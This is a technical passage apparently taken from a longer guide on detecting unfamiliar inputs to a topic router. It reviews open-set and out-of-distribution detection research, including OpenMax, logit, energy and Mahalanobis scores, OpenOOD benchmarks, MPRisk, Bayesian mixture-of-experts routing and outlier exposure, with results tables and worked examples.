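Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ImageNet images from known categories, 15,000 from unknown ones and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network and 3,450 more (4.3% of the total) than softmax with a well-chosen rejection threshold. Thresholding softmax therefore achieved about two thirds of OpenMax's gain over the unmodified network. The 1-vs-Set machine did much worse, with an F-measure of 0.407 against 0.595 for OpenMax.

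OpenMax often fails when the unknown class is closely related to a known one. An unfamiliar species of shark produces much the same pattern of scores as a familiar one, so its distance from that class's mean is small. The same applies to an image that an attacker has altered to pass as a similar class. Fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances made the system reject more unknown and fooling images, but also more images that it should have accepted.

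Bendale and Boult also prove that thresholding the "unknown" probability limits open space risk. Their proof uses distance between activation vectors, so an input very unlike the training data can still be accepted as a known class if the network gives it a typical pattern of scores.

### Better classifiers as better detectors

By 2021 researchers had published many methods more elaborate than a plain classifier with a threshold, and most reported large gains over it. Vaze and colleagues asked whether the plain classifier had been a weak one. On standard small image benchmarks, they found a correlation of 0.95 between a model's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across different architectures on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown categories close to the known ones and 0.63 for distant ones. Within a single family of networks, it was at least 0.99.

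They then trained the plain classifier for longer, with more varied versions of each image and slightly softened labels. To judge whether an input is known, they used the largest logit instead of the top softmax probability. The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10, which has six known and four unknown classes of small images, and TinyImageNet, which has 20 known and 180 unknown. ARPL+CS, one of the best methods at the time, trains partly on generated images that stand in for unknown classes.

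| Method | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier as previously reported, top softmax probability | 0.677 | 0.577 |
| ARPL+CS as previously reported | 0.910 | 0.782 |
| Better-trained plain classifier, top softmax probability | 0.901 | 0.827 |
| Better-trained plain classifier, largest logit | 0.936 | 0.830 |
| ARPL+CS with the better training | 0.939 | 0.825 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training, and with equal training the elaborate method had no clear advantage. A developer should therefore compare any new detector with a well-trained version of the existing router.

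Vaze and colleagues explain the link through calibration, but this explanation is at best incomplete. They argue that a more accurate classifier tends to have confidence levels that match its error rates, so low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong. However, calibration concerns inputs from the known classes and doesn't limit how confident the classifier can be about other inputs.

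### Detecting the absence of familiar features

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives a different explanation of why the largest logit works. A network computes the logit for class k as a weighted sum, Σ_j w_kj z_j, where z_j is the strength of a learned feature j. An image of a new kind of object contains few of the features that count towards any known class, so all its logits tend to be small. On this account, a low score reflects the absence of familiar features, not necessarily the presence of new ones.

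To test this, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and showed it seven others. They blurred the object in each familiar image to find which features depended on it, then worked out how much each type of feature lowered the largest logit in 857 images of unfamiliar objects. Weaker activation of the features that normally support a class accounted for virtually all the variation in the novelty score. Features that count against the known classes contributed almost nothing, although one might expect them to activate strongly if the network were detecting something new.

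The hypothesis also predicts that a partly hidden familiar object will look novel. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar objects, AUROC for separating them from unfamiliar ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Training on extra classes should also help, by giving the network more specific features. When they added 80 classes to the ten known ones during training, AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score at test time used only the logits of the original ten. A developer could try the same with a router by training it to recognise many topics that have no evaluator.

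Dietterich and Guyer did not test a more worrying prediction. If an image shows a familiar object beside a novel one, the familiar object should produce a high logit and the novel one should go undetected. Suppose a ship's doctor writes three paragraphs about a patient's seasickness tablets and then asks how much cargo the deck can carry. The medical features would probably give medicine a high logit, and the router would send the whole message to the medicine evaluator. They suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each separately. For text, this might mean scoring each question or passage.

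OpenMax might do better on such a message, because an extra subject changes the overall pattern of scores. But it may also reject mixtures of familiar things. Bendale and Boult show a photo of a lizard and a jeep, both known classes. OpenMax rejected the whole photo but accepted it when they cropped it to either object. A router using OpenMax could reject the lawsuit question from earlier in the same way.

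### What later tests found

Later work confirmed that the difficult inputs to detect are those closely related to known classes. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to confuse such inputs with known classes with high confidence. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's account, since these inputs have most of the familiar features.

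Later results give less support to the link between accuracy and detection. In *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition*, Brignac and Mahalanobis (2024) ran the largest-logit method and got an AUROC of 0.748 on CIFAR-10 and 0.629 on TinyImageNet, far below the 0.936 and 0.830 in the table. They used a different network and, on CIFAR-10, a different choice of known classes, so this isn't a failed replication, but it suggests that the method's success depends heavily on the details of training. Their own system, which uses one network to detect unknown inputs and another to classify the rest, reached 0.975 on CIFAR-10. However, they trained it on half of the unknown classes, which a developer facing unknown unknowns can't do.

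Open-set studies usually hold out some classes from a dataset as the novel inputs, while OOD studies use entirely different datasets. In the largest comparison, Wang and colleagues, including Vaze, ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other.

On small datasets, they too found that more accurate models detected novel inputs better, but on large ones the relationship was reversed. But they compared a handful of training methods, whereas the strongest correlations in the earlier study came from different-sized networks in one family. Both results can be true, because making the same kind of classifier more accurate may help detection even if choosing a training method for its accuracy does not.

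Wang and colleagues recommend scores that preserve the overall strength of a network's features, such as the largest logit and the closely related energy score. Their detailed results weaken the case for using these scores in routing. With a standard classifier on large datasets, the largest logit and the top softmax probability both averaged an AUROC of 0.807 for detecting new classes. The largest logit did better only at detecting familiar classes in an altered form, such as drawings or blurred photos (0.779 against 0.755). In a router, that advantage may just mean more false alarms, as with the Swahili conversations.

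The comparison also covered outlier exposure, which trains a classifier on examples to reject. It was easily the best method on small OOD benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 0.986 against 0.934 for standard training. It did worse than standard training on a test with unfamiliar bird species similar to the known ones, scoring 0.738 or 0.703, depending on the examples used, against 0.793. Wang and colleagues found that the method works well when its training examples resemble the novel test inputs, but that such examples are hard to find for large, varied datasets.

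They also found that pictures of house numbers produced unusual activity in the early layers of a network trained on animals and vehicles, but the activity looked more ordinary by the later layers. A detector that uses only the final scores can therefore miss signs of novelty in the earlier layers.

### Estimating whether a decision is right

Even a good open-set system makes mistakes, so it helps to know which of its decisions to check. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) presents a score for this, MPRisk, which ranks the system's decisions by how likely they are to be wrong without changing them.

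An open-set system can err by accepting an unknown input, accepting a known input under the wrong class, or rejecting a known input. MPRisk estimates a probability P_k for each known class and P_0 for "unknown". If the system accepts an input as class k, the risk of a false acceptance is P_0, and the risk of a wrong class is the sum of the probabilities for the other known classes. If the system rejects the input, the risk of a false rejection is 1 − P_0.

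Suppose the estimated probabilities for a question are 0.45 for medicine, 0.15 for law, 0.05 for code and 0.35 for unknown. Accepting it as medicine carries a 0.35 risk that it belongs to no known domain and a 0.20 risk that it belongs to law or code. Rejecting it carries a 0.65 risk of turning away a question that some evaluator could have judged.

A corrupted input from a known class can land far from every known class in feature space, which makes P_0 high and the rejection look safe. MPRisk therefore adds a penalty for rejected inputs whose position in feature space is uncertain, such as badly blurred photos. The final score is a weighted sum of the three risks and this penalty, with weights chosen on a labelled validation set.

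Erlygin and colleagues tested MPRisk on four image and audio benchmarks and five text benchmarks. They measured how well it ranked wrong decisions ahead of right ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. On Whale, a benchmark for identifying individual whales and dolphins, MPRisk scored 0.94 when the system accepted 20% of unknown inputs, compared with 0.83 for the earlier method HolUE and 0.70 for the top softmax probability.

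The gains on text were smaller. CLINC150 is the benchmark closest to routing, since it involves sorting requests to a chatbot and rejecting those outside its scope. When the system accepted 10% of unknown requests, MPRisk scored 0.71, HolUE 0.69 and the top softmax probability 0.68. On Yahoo Answers, a set of questions sorted by topic, MPRisk scored 0.66 and HolUE 0.77. Nearly all the errors there were false rejections, which HolUE ranks well.

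With equal weights, MPRisk's score on CLINC150 fell from 0.71 to 0.14, so a developer needs labelled examples of the system's mistakes to set the weights before using it. With those examples, a simpler approach may work just as well. Erlygin and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical classifier, to predict errors from 14 measurements that included MPRisk's components. It beat MPRisk in 11 of the 15 text comparisons.

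MPRisk may also underestimate the risk from near-novel inputs. Its formula for P_0 assumes that unknown classes are spread evenly across feature space, but near-novel inputs cluster around the known classes. For example, a question about a veterinary drug that the medicine evaluator can't judge might be so close to ordinary medical questions that P_0 is tiny. MPRisk would then rank the decision to accept that question among those that least need checking.

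## Novelty scores read from a trained classifier

A developer can compute a novelty score from a trained router without retraining it. Researchers call this post-hoc detection. Some scores use the logits, which the router produces anyway. Others use the features, the list of numbers the network computes just before the logits.

### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max_k p_k, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed as a baseline in 2016. A low value means that the classifier gives no known domain a high probability, which the detector treats as a sign of novelty.

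The maximum logit, max_k z_k, is computed without the softmax. It is low when the input's features give little support to any domain, even if one domain's logit is much higher than the rest.

The energy score combines all the logits:

E(x) = −log(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

The energy is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. Log-sum-exp works like a smoothed maximum because one large logit makes it large. If every logit is low, the energy is high and the detector flags the input.

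The ship question had logits of 2.0 for medicine, 0.5 for law and 0.1 for code. The table shows how each score changes when all three logits are 8 lower.

| Score | Original logits | All logits 8 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Maximum logit | 2.0 | −6.0 |
| Log-sum-exp (energy with the sign reversed) | 2.3 | −5.7 |

The maximum logit and the energy keep the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The three scores are related by

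log(max_k p_k) = max_k z_k − log-sum-exp,

so the top probability depends only on the difference between the other two scores.

The maximum logit and the energy carry nearly the same information when there are few domains. The log-sum-exp used to compute the energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most log K, which is 1.1 for three domains and 6.9 for a thousand. The developer of a small router can therefore use either.

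The overall level of the logits could help with the lawsuit question, which got probabilities of 0.48 for medicine and 0.47 for law. Logits of 5.0, 4.98 and 2.74 would produce those probabilities, and their log-sum-exp is 5.7. A detector that accepts inputs with a log-sum-exp above 4 would accept the lawsuit question and flag the ship question, whereas a limit on the top probability flagged the lawsuit question and accepted the ship question.

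This works only if novel inputs get lower logits, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. The usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so adding a constant to every logit leaves it unchanged. In Dietterich and Guyer's account, unfamiliar objects get lower logits because they lack the features that raise them, but a developer has to check this on real inputs.

### Scores from the features

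The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class mean, allowing for how much the features normally vary. If e(x) is the feature vector of input x and μ_c is the mean for domain c, the score is

M(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where the covariance matrix Σ describes how the training features spread around their class means. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences in directions where known inputs vary a lot.

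Suppose a router has two features, which vary independently. Among medical questions, the first has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1. A question 3 units from the medical mean on the first feature alone scores 3²/3² = 1, which is ordinary. A question 3 units away on the second alone scores 3²/1² = 9, which is suspicious, although both are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance.

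A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance takes the distance between the input and the training data as a whole, and subtracts it from the original score. This reduces the influence of directions that have little to do with the classes.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from e(x) to its k-th closest training example:

N(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x₍k₎)‖,

where x₍k₎ is that example. The Mahalanobis score treats each domain as a single oval cloud, but the nearest-neighbour score doesn't. If medical questions form separate clusters for dosage and surgery, a point midway between them may be close to the medical mean and far from every actual question. The nearest-neighbour score can flag it, and the Mahalanobis score may not.

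### How the scores compare on images

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, tested about 40 methods on four collections of known images, the largest of which has the 1,000 ImageNet categories. For ImageNet, the near-novel images came from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images in 980 other categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-selected images. The far-novel images included textures and photos of plants and animals. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method's settings on novel classes that didn't appear in the final test. Some earlier researchers had tuned on the test images, which makes a detector look better than it would be in use.

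The table gives AUROC for the scores above and for ASH, which deletes weak feature activations and rescales the rest before computing the energy. All ten CIFAR-10 classes are known here, so the figures aren't comparable with those from the open-set tests that held out four.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
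| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

None of these methods is best on every benchmark. Nearest neighbour is the best of them on CIFAR-10 but does worse than the 2016 baseline, maximum softmax probability, on near-novel ImageNet images. ASH is the best on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, and it beats the baseline by only two points on near-novel ImageNet images, compared with ten on far-novel ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods on far novelty.

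The gap between near and far on ImageNet arises partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted the test sets by how hard they were for detectors. With 1,000 varied categories, it was difficult to decide which novel images were close in meaning. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the maximum softmax probability scored 0.803 on near-novel images and 0.778 on far ones. Far novelty is usually easier to detect, but a developer can't assume this holds for a particular router.

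The ImageNet rankings may not hold for text routers, which are usually transformers. The figures above come from ResNets, an older type of image network. When Zhang and colleagues switched to transformers, ASH lost much of its advantage, while relative Mahalanobis distance improved. The transformers were about five percentage points more accurate at classification but no better overall at detecting novelty.

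Running time and privacy may also decide the choice of method. The maximum softmax probability and the maximum logit add almost nothing to the router's running time, while some other methods, including nearest neighbour, can take orders of magnitude longer to compute. Nearest neighbour also requires the developer to store features for the training examples, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this makes it vulnerable to privacy attacks. That would be a serious drawback for a router trained on real patients' questions.

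Zhang and colleagues then added covariate shift by counting corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of the 1,000 known categories as known. They kept the novel images the same. Near-novel AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods. The AUROC of the maximum softmax probability dropped from 0.760 to 0.608 on near-novel images and from 0.852 to 0.723 on far ones. MOS, which first sorts images into broad groups and then into classes, lost the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. The best combination of training method and score on near-novel images reached only 0.697.

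They treat the extra flags as mistakes because a person would still recognise a blurred dog as a dog. But the classifier often misclassified such images, and its accuracy was 54% on the enlarged set of known images, compared with 76% on the original set. Some of the flags were therefore warranted, and AUROC on such a test may understate how useful a detector is.

### Known classes in the novel test set

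A detector can also score worse than it should if some of the "novel" test images show known classes. Zhang and colleagues left out 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 scene photos that overlapped with CIFAR classes. Researchers have also built cleaner test sets, such as NINCO and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-OOD uses categories from a larger version of ImageNet that don't overlap in meaning with the usual 1,000.

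*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a widely used near-novelty benchmark whose novel set included a class from the model's training data. Correcting the test raised the detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector rated the supposedly novel inputs as more familiar than the known ones, which is reasonable if the model learned that class in training.

A developer could make the same mistake when testing a router on a file of miscellaneous questions. If some of them are misfiled medical questions, a good detector will accept them, and the test will count those acceptances as errors.

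### The effect of the classifier's training

Vaze and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers detect novel inputs better, while Wang and colleagues found the reverse on large datasets. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, investigated this with 56 versions of the ResNet-50 network, all trained on ImageNet in different ways. They tested 21 detectors on each version, using eight sets of novel images.

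Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76%, the level of the standard training method, and then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Krumpl and colleagues argue that the earlier studies covered different parts of this pattern. Across all the models the correlation was 0.04, so accuracy alone is almost useless for predicting detection.

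Some of the drops are large, even though the average decline is weak. According to the supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors*, standard training gave an accuracy of 76.2% and an average AUROC of 0.891 over all detectors and test sets. A newer training recipe raised accuracy to 80.9% but cut AUROC to 0.743. That recipe, which blends pairs of images and their labels, among other techniques, produces a more compressed feature space in which known and novel images overlap more. AugMix, which trains on altered versions of each image, improved both figures slightly, to 77.6% and 0.897.

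The best detector depends on the model. Krumpl and colleagues found that the choice of detector accounted for 7% of the variation in AUROC, and the particular pairing of detector and model for 21%. Several leading methods performed at or near their best on the standard model, probably because researchers had developed them on it. For models with unusual or heavily regularised training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, such as nearest neighbour, which are usually more stable.

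They also recommend GRAM, which checks for unusual correlations between features at several layers of the network. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, GRAM scored 0.617 on near-novel ImageNet images, among the worst of the methods tested. Krumpl and colleagues used an implementation closer to the original, which includes the intermediate layers, and GRAM ranked second of 21. A poor benchmark result can therefore be due to the implementation as much as the method.

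Retraining or replacing a router may make novelty detection worse even if routing accuracy improves, so developers should repeat the detection test after each change.

### Whether the scores measure novelty

Li and colleagues argue that better logit or feature scores won't solve the underlying problem, because neither kind measures novelty. Logit scores measure uncertainty about the known labels, and feature scores measure whether the input's features are unusual.

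Their simplest demonstration uses a network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs. Its training had never required it to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the known images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

The same could happen in a router trained on medicine, law and code. Doses and symptoms distinguish medical questions from legal and coding ones, but they also appear in veterinary questions. If the router learned nothing else about medical questions, a veterinary question would have the same features as one about human medicine, and no score computed from those features could separate them.

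To estimate how much information is missing in larger models, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate known from novel images using their features and correct labels. They then tested it on held-out images. An ordinary detector isn't trained on labelled novel examples, so the oracle approximates the best that any feature score could do. Even so, it couldn't cleanly separate ImageNet from the hardest novel images. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

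Existing scores also did much worse than the oracle. One reason is that Mahalanobis distance uses every direction in feature space, although only a few help detect any particular kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions, using the novel images to choose them, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. For transformers, this achieved nearly all the improvement possible from better use of the features. But directions that helped detect one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of novel input to expect can't choose them in advance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a similar gap between an oracle and unsupervised scores on other tests.

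Logit scores can also fail when known inputs are ambiguous, like the lawsuit question. Many ImageNet photos contain objects from several classes, and models are less certain about them. When Li and colleagues used just these photos as the known images, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Logit scores can fail, too, when novel inputs get confident predictions. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it had for real trucks. Large ImageNet models also made confident predictions on pictures of striped patterns, and every logit score performed at about chance on them.

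Across 14 models and three sets of novel images, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, so about two thirds of the novel images passed as known. The maximum logit, the energy score and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) each averaged above 60%. *OpenOOD v1.5* classes two of the three novel sets, one of textures and one of plants and animals, as far novelty, so the misses weren't limited to near-novel images.

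### A test on language

Li and colleagues' language test is closer to a text router. They used BART, a language model that its developers had trained further on Multi-NLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. BART was 96.3% accurate on familiar data. The supposedly novel inputs came from SNLI, which has sentence pairs based on image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

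On SNLI, all four logit scores had an FPR@95 between 95.0% and 95.7%. Random scoring would give 95%, so the scores carried almost no information about where a sentence pair came from. On QNLI, FPR@95 was between 82.6% and 88.4%, only a little better than chance.

SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs mainly in its source, so this is covariate shift. A model that handles SNLI's caption sentences well doesn't need to flag them, which makes the SNLI result less damaging than it looks. QNLI is a stronger test because matching a question with its answer is a different task. A router has much the same weakness if it gives high medicine logits to questions that the medicine evaluator can't judge.

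### Ensembles, hybrids and density models

One possible remedy is to train several models and flag the inputs on which they disagree. This is meant to separate two kinds of uncertainty. If θ stands for the parameters of one model and the average is over all plausible models, then

H(average of p(y|x, θ)) = average of H(p(y|x, θ)) + I(y; θ).

H is entropy. The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each model, which would be high for the lawsuit question if every model were split between medicine and law. The second term, called epistemic uncertainty, is high when the models are each confident but disagree.

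Li and colleagues object that this is still uncertainty about which known label to assign. It also shrinks as training data accumulate, because fewer models remain plausible, although novel inputs don't become rarer. They showed this with a Bayesian classifier, which averages over plausible parameter settings, trained to label airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, it got worse at detecting novel inputs, and its performance approached that of a single ordinary model.

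This demonstration may exaggerate the problem for large networks. It modeled uncertainty only in the final linear layer, which has so few parameters that the data soon determine them. Large networks that agree on all the training data could still disagree about inputs far from it. But they aren't guaranteed to, especially if they all learned the same features and none of those features separates cats from dogs.

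Combining scores didn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to the maximum softmax probability, which improved detection of textures for some models but didn't clearly help on the other two novel sets. ViM, a more elaborate hybrid, was also inconsistent. Combining two scores helps when one detects inputs that the other misses, but both miss a dog if the classifier computes cat-like features for it.

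A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution, p(x), without using a classifier. But detection depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), and knowing the denominator doesn't reveal the numerator. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and novel inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the known inputs gives −2 and +2 the same novelty score, although novel inputs are far more common around +2. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Flagging larger numbers gives 0.92, but choosing that rule requires knowing where the novel inputs lie.

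Better density models were sometimes worse detectors. The Mahalanobis score is based on a density model that gives each class a bell-shaped distribution with covariance Σ. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured Σ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, the model fitted known images less well but detected novel ones better. This may help explain the score's poor results on ImageNet. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, did very badly at detecting textures, which it could reconstruct accurately from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

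The result also depends on how finely a density model divides its inputs. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model of breed frequencies could rate any dog as 100 times less typical than any cat, although both are familiar. A text model could treat a medical question as novel because it names a rare drug. To avoid this, the developer has to decide in advance which differences matter.

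Like Wang and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that training on examples of novel inputs works mainly when the examples resemble the novel inputs that arrive later.

### What broad pretraining and easier tasks change

Li and colleagues concede that training on broad data before training on the known classes helps. A model trained on many kinds of images learns features that its later task doesn't require, and some of these separate known inputs from novel ones. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ImageNet transformer with DINOv2, a model of the same size trained on a much larger collection of unlabelled images. With only a linear classifier added, DINOv2 did better on every detection test, for both near and far novelty, with and without covariate shift. CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, did much better on far novelty but had mixed results on near novelty.

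Scaling up the model doesn't remove the problem. The largest DINOv2 model that Li and colleagues tested still had an oracle error of over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best ordinary score fell well short of the oracle. Some of the apparent gains also arose because models had already been trained on the "novel" categories. Detection improved sharply in models pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, which is the source of the ImageNet-OOD images.

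Most text routers start from a language model pretrained on text about many subjects, so they should benefit from that pretraining. The benefit may be larger for feature scores than for logits, which keep only the information that helps to choose between the known labels. In Li and colleagues' language test, BART's logits were poor at detecting unfamiliar data despite broad pretraining, but the test didn't include feature scores.

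Krumpl and colleagues' results also suggest that the criticism applies less to feature scores than to logit scores. They tested whether detectors were only flagging inputs that were hard to classify. This was largely true of the maximum softmax probability, whose AUROC was 0.907 for novel images against correctly classified known ones, but only 0.677 against misclassified ones. Nearest neighbour fell much less, from 0.891 to 0.840, and GRAM stayed at 0.897. With standard training, all 21 detectors beat chance even against misclassified images.

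A score that measures something other than novelty can still be useful if it tends to correlate with novelty in a pipeline's traffic, as it often does for far novelty. ASH's AUROC of 0.957 on far-novel ImageNet images might be good enough for a medical chatbot whose operator only wants to catch inputs such as pasted server logs. It offers little reassurance to an operator worried about veterinary questions, which are harder to detect and more likely to get a plausible but wrong verdict.

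### Bayesian routers inside language models

Some researchers have applied the idea of epistemic uncertainty to routers inside language models. Many large language models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains dozens of small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). These experts aren't evaluators and needn't correspond to topics, but the internal router also uses logits and softmax, and it also picks experts for every input, however unfamiliar.

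Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, replace its fixed logits with a probability distribution. A small added network reads the token's representation u and predicts a correction Δμ and a covariance matrix Σ. The logits then follow

z ~ Normal(z₀ + Δμ, Σ),

where z₀ is the original router's output. The model draws a number of samples from this distribution (35 in their cost estimates), averages the resulting softmax probabilities and picks the top experts. Training rewards correct answers and penalises distributions that stray far from one centred on z₀ with a variance of 1 for each logit. The novelty score is the sum of the predicted variances, averaged over the modified layers. On a model with 3 billion parameters, this added about 1% to the computation.

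They trained that model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and tested whether the score was higher for questions from other sources. The near-novel questions came from two sets of school science exam questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and the far-novel ones from medical and legal exams. An earlier thesis on the same method, *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), also tested the entropy of the model's final answer, which requires no access to the internal router. The table combines AUROC figures from both studies.

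| Signal | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router, entropy of expert choice | 0.612 | 0.633 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Ordinary router, entropy of final answer | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.762 | 0.783 |
| Bayesian router, predicted variance | 0.609 | 0.709 | 0.844 | 0.834 |
| Bayesian router, entropy of final answer | 0.613 | 0.713 | 0.853 | 0.843 |

The Bayesian router clearly helps with medicine and law, apparently because it makes the model less overconfident. Reading the internal router seems to add nothing further, since the entropy of the Bayesian model's final answer slightly beats the predicted variance on all four tests. Li and Wicker credit the predicted variance, but they compare it with the entropy of expert choice, which is a weaker baseline than the entropy of the final answer.

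Li and Wicker also say that the predicted variance captures correlations between experts. The sum of the variances can't capture them directly, because correlations appear only in the off-diagonal entries of Σ. In the thesis, a simpler version that ignored correlations scored 0.835 on medicine, compared with 0.844 for the full version.

Another variant predicts a single temperature for each token to control how random the choice of experts is. The temperature was useless as a novelty score, with AUROC between 0.50 and 0.52. For the entropy of expert choice in this variant, the thesis reports 0.683 on medicine, while the later paper reports 0.834.

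These results fit the criticism of uncertainty scores fairly well. The Bayesian router learns how uncertain to be from familiar questions only, and it improved detection of far novelty but not of ARC-Easy. That may be harmless, since easy school science is close enough to OpenBookQA that the model may answer it well. The gains on medicine could also reflect difficulty more than novelty. Li found that the ordinary model, even after training on medical questions, got only 55% of them right, compared with 75% on OpenBookQA, so a score that rises with difficulty would separate the two sets without detecting anything about the subject.

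Li and Wicker tested only multiple-choice questions, where the model's uncertainty at a single token can represent its uncertainty about the whole answer. An evaluator that reads a long conversation has no such token, so the method would need a way to combine uncertainty across thousands of tokens.

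## Adding a category for everything else

The novelty scores above come from routers trained only to choose among known domains. A developer can instead give the router an explicit way to answer "none of these". One method trains an extra class on examples from outside the known domains. Another, outlier exposure, keeps the original classes but trains the router to give them similar probabilities on such examples. If the router is a language model, the developer can add "none" to the domains listed in its prompt. In each case "none" should mean "unknown", unlike RouteGuard's null route, which means "safe".

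### An extra class trained on other material

With an extra class, softmax covers K + 1 logits, and the probability of "none" is

p_none = exp(z_none) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K) + exp(z_none)).

The extra class adds the term missing from the ordinary formula. The ship question had logits of 2.0 for medicine, 0.5 for law and 0.1 for code. If the extra class gets a logit of 3.0, "none" has a probability of 0.66 and medicine has 0.24, so the router rejects the question. If the extra class gets −1.0, "none" has a probability of only 0.04 and the question goes to the medicine evaluator as before. The outcome depends on whether the question resembles the examples the developer put in the extra class.

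Li and colleagues tested this with a small image classifier. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, then gave it images from the other categories in the same dataset. The classifier put bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Similarly, a router whose extra class contains questions about cooking and sport might reject a question about baking but send a veterinary question to the medicine evaluator.

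Two categories are a very small sample of "everything else", so this test illustrates the weakness but doesn't measure how well a broad collection would work. But Li and colleagues doubt that a developer can usually collect a representative sample. They give the example of self-driving cars, which will certainly encounter unfamiliar situations, but different ones each time.

Some developers manufacture part of the extra class. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, describe a classifier for chatbot requests whose extra class has two sources. One is a set of general-knowledge questions from an unrelated dataset. The other consists of artificial points in feature space, each made by mixing the features of two requests from different known classes:

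h_none = θ h_b + (1 − θ) h_a, with θ drawn at random between 0 and 1.

Each artificial point lies on the line between two known requests. Training on these points teaches the classifier to leave gaps between its classes, where near-novel inputs may fall. But the lawsuit question from earlier also lies between medicine and law, so a router trained this way could learn to reject questions that two of its evaluators can handle together.

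DROID also rejects any request whose top probability is below a threshold. Rashwan and colleagues usually choose the threshold that gives the highest accuracy on known requests. Raising the threshold can never improve that accuracy, so the chosen threshold should reject no correctly classified request in the validation data. The extra class therefore probably accounts for most rejections. Rashwan and colleagues report F1 gains of 8% to 20% on out-of-scope requests over earlier methods, with the largest gains where training data were scarce.

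### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure adds no class. It trains the router on known inputs and outliers together, with the loss

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over known inputs + λ × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers.

Here f(x) stands for the router's probabilities and ℓ is the cross-entropy, which measures how far they are from a target. In the first term, the target is the correct domain y, and the loss for one input is −log p_y. This is ordinary training. In the second term, the target u gives every domain a probability of 1/K, so the loss for one outlier is

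−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K) / K.

This is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. The constant λ sets how much the outliers count.

If the ship question were one of the outliers, its probabilities of 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11 would give a loss of 1.45. Three equal probabilities would give the lowest possible loss, 1.10, so training would make the probabilities more equal. Once they were all near a third, a limit of 0.4 on the top probability would correctly flag the ship question and accept the lawsuit question, whose top probability was 0.48.

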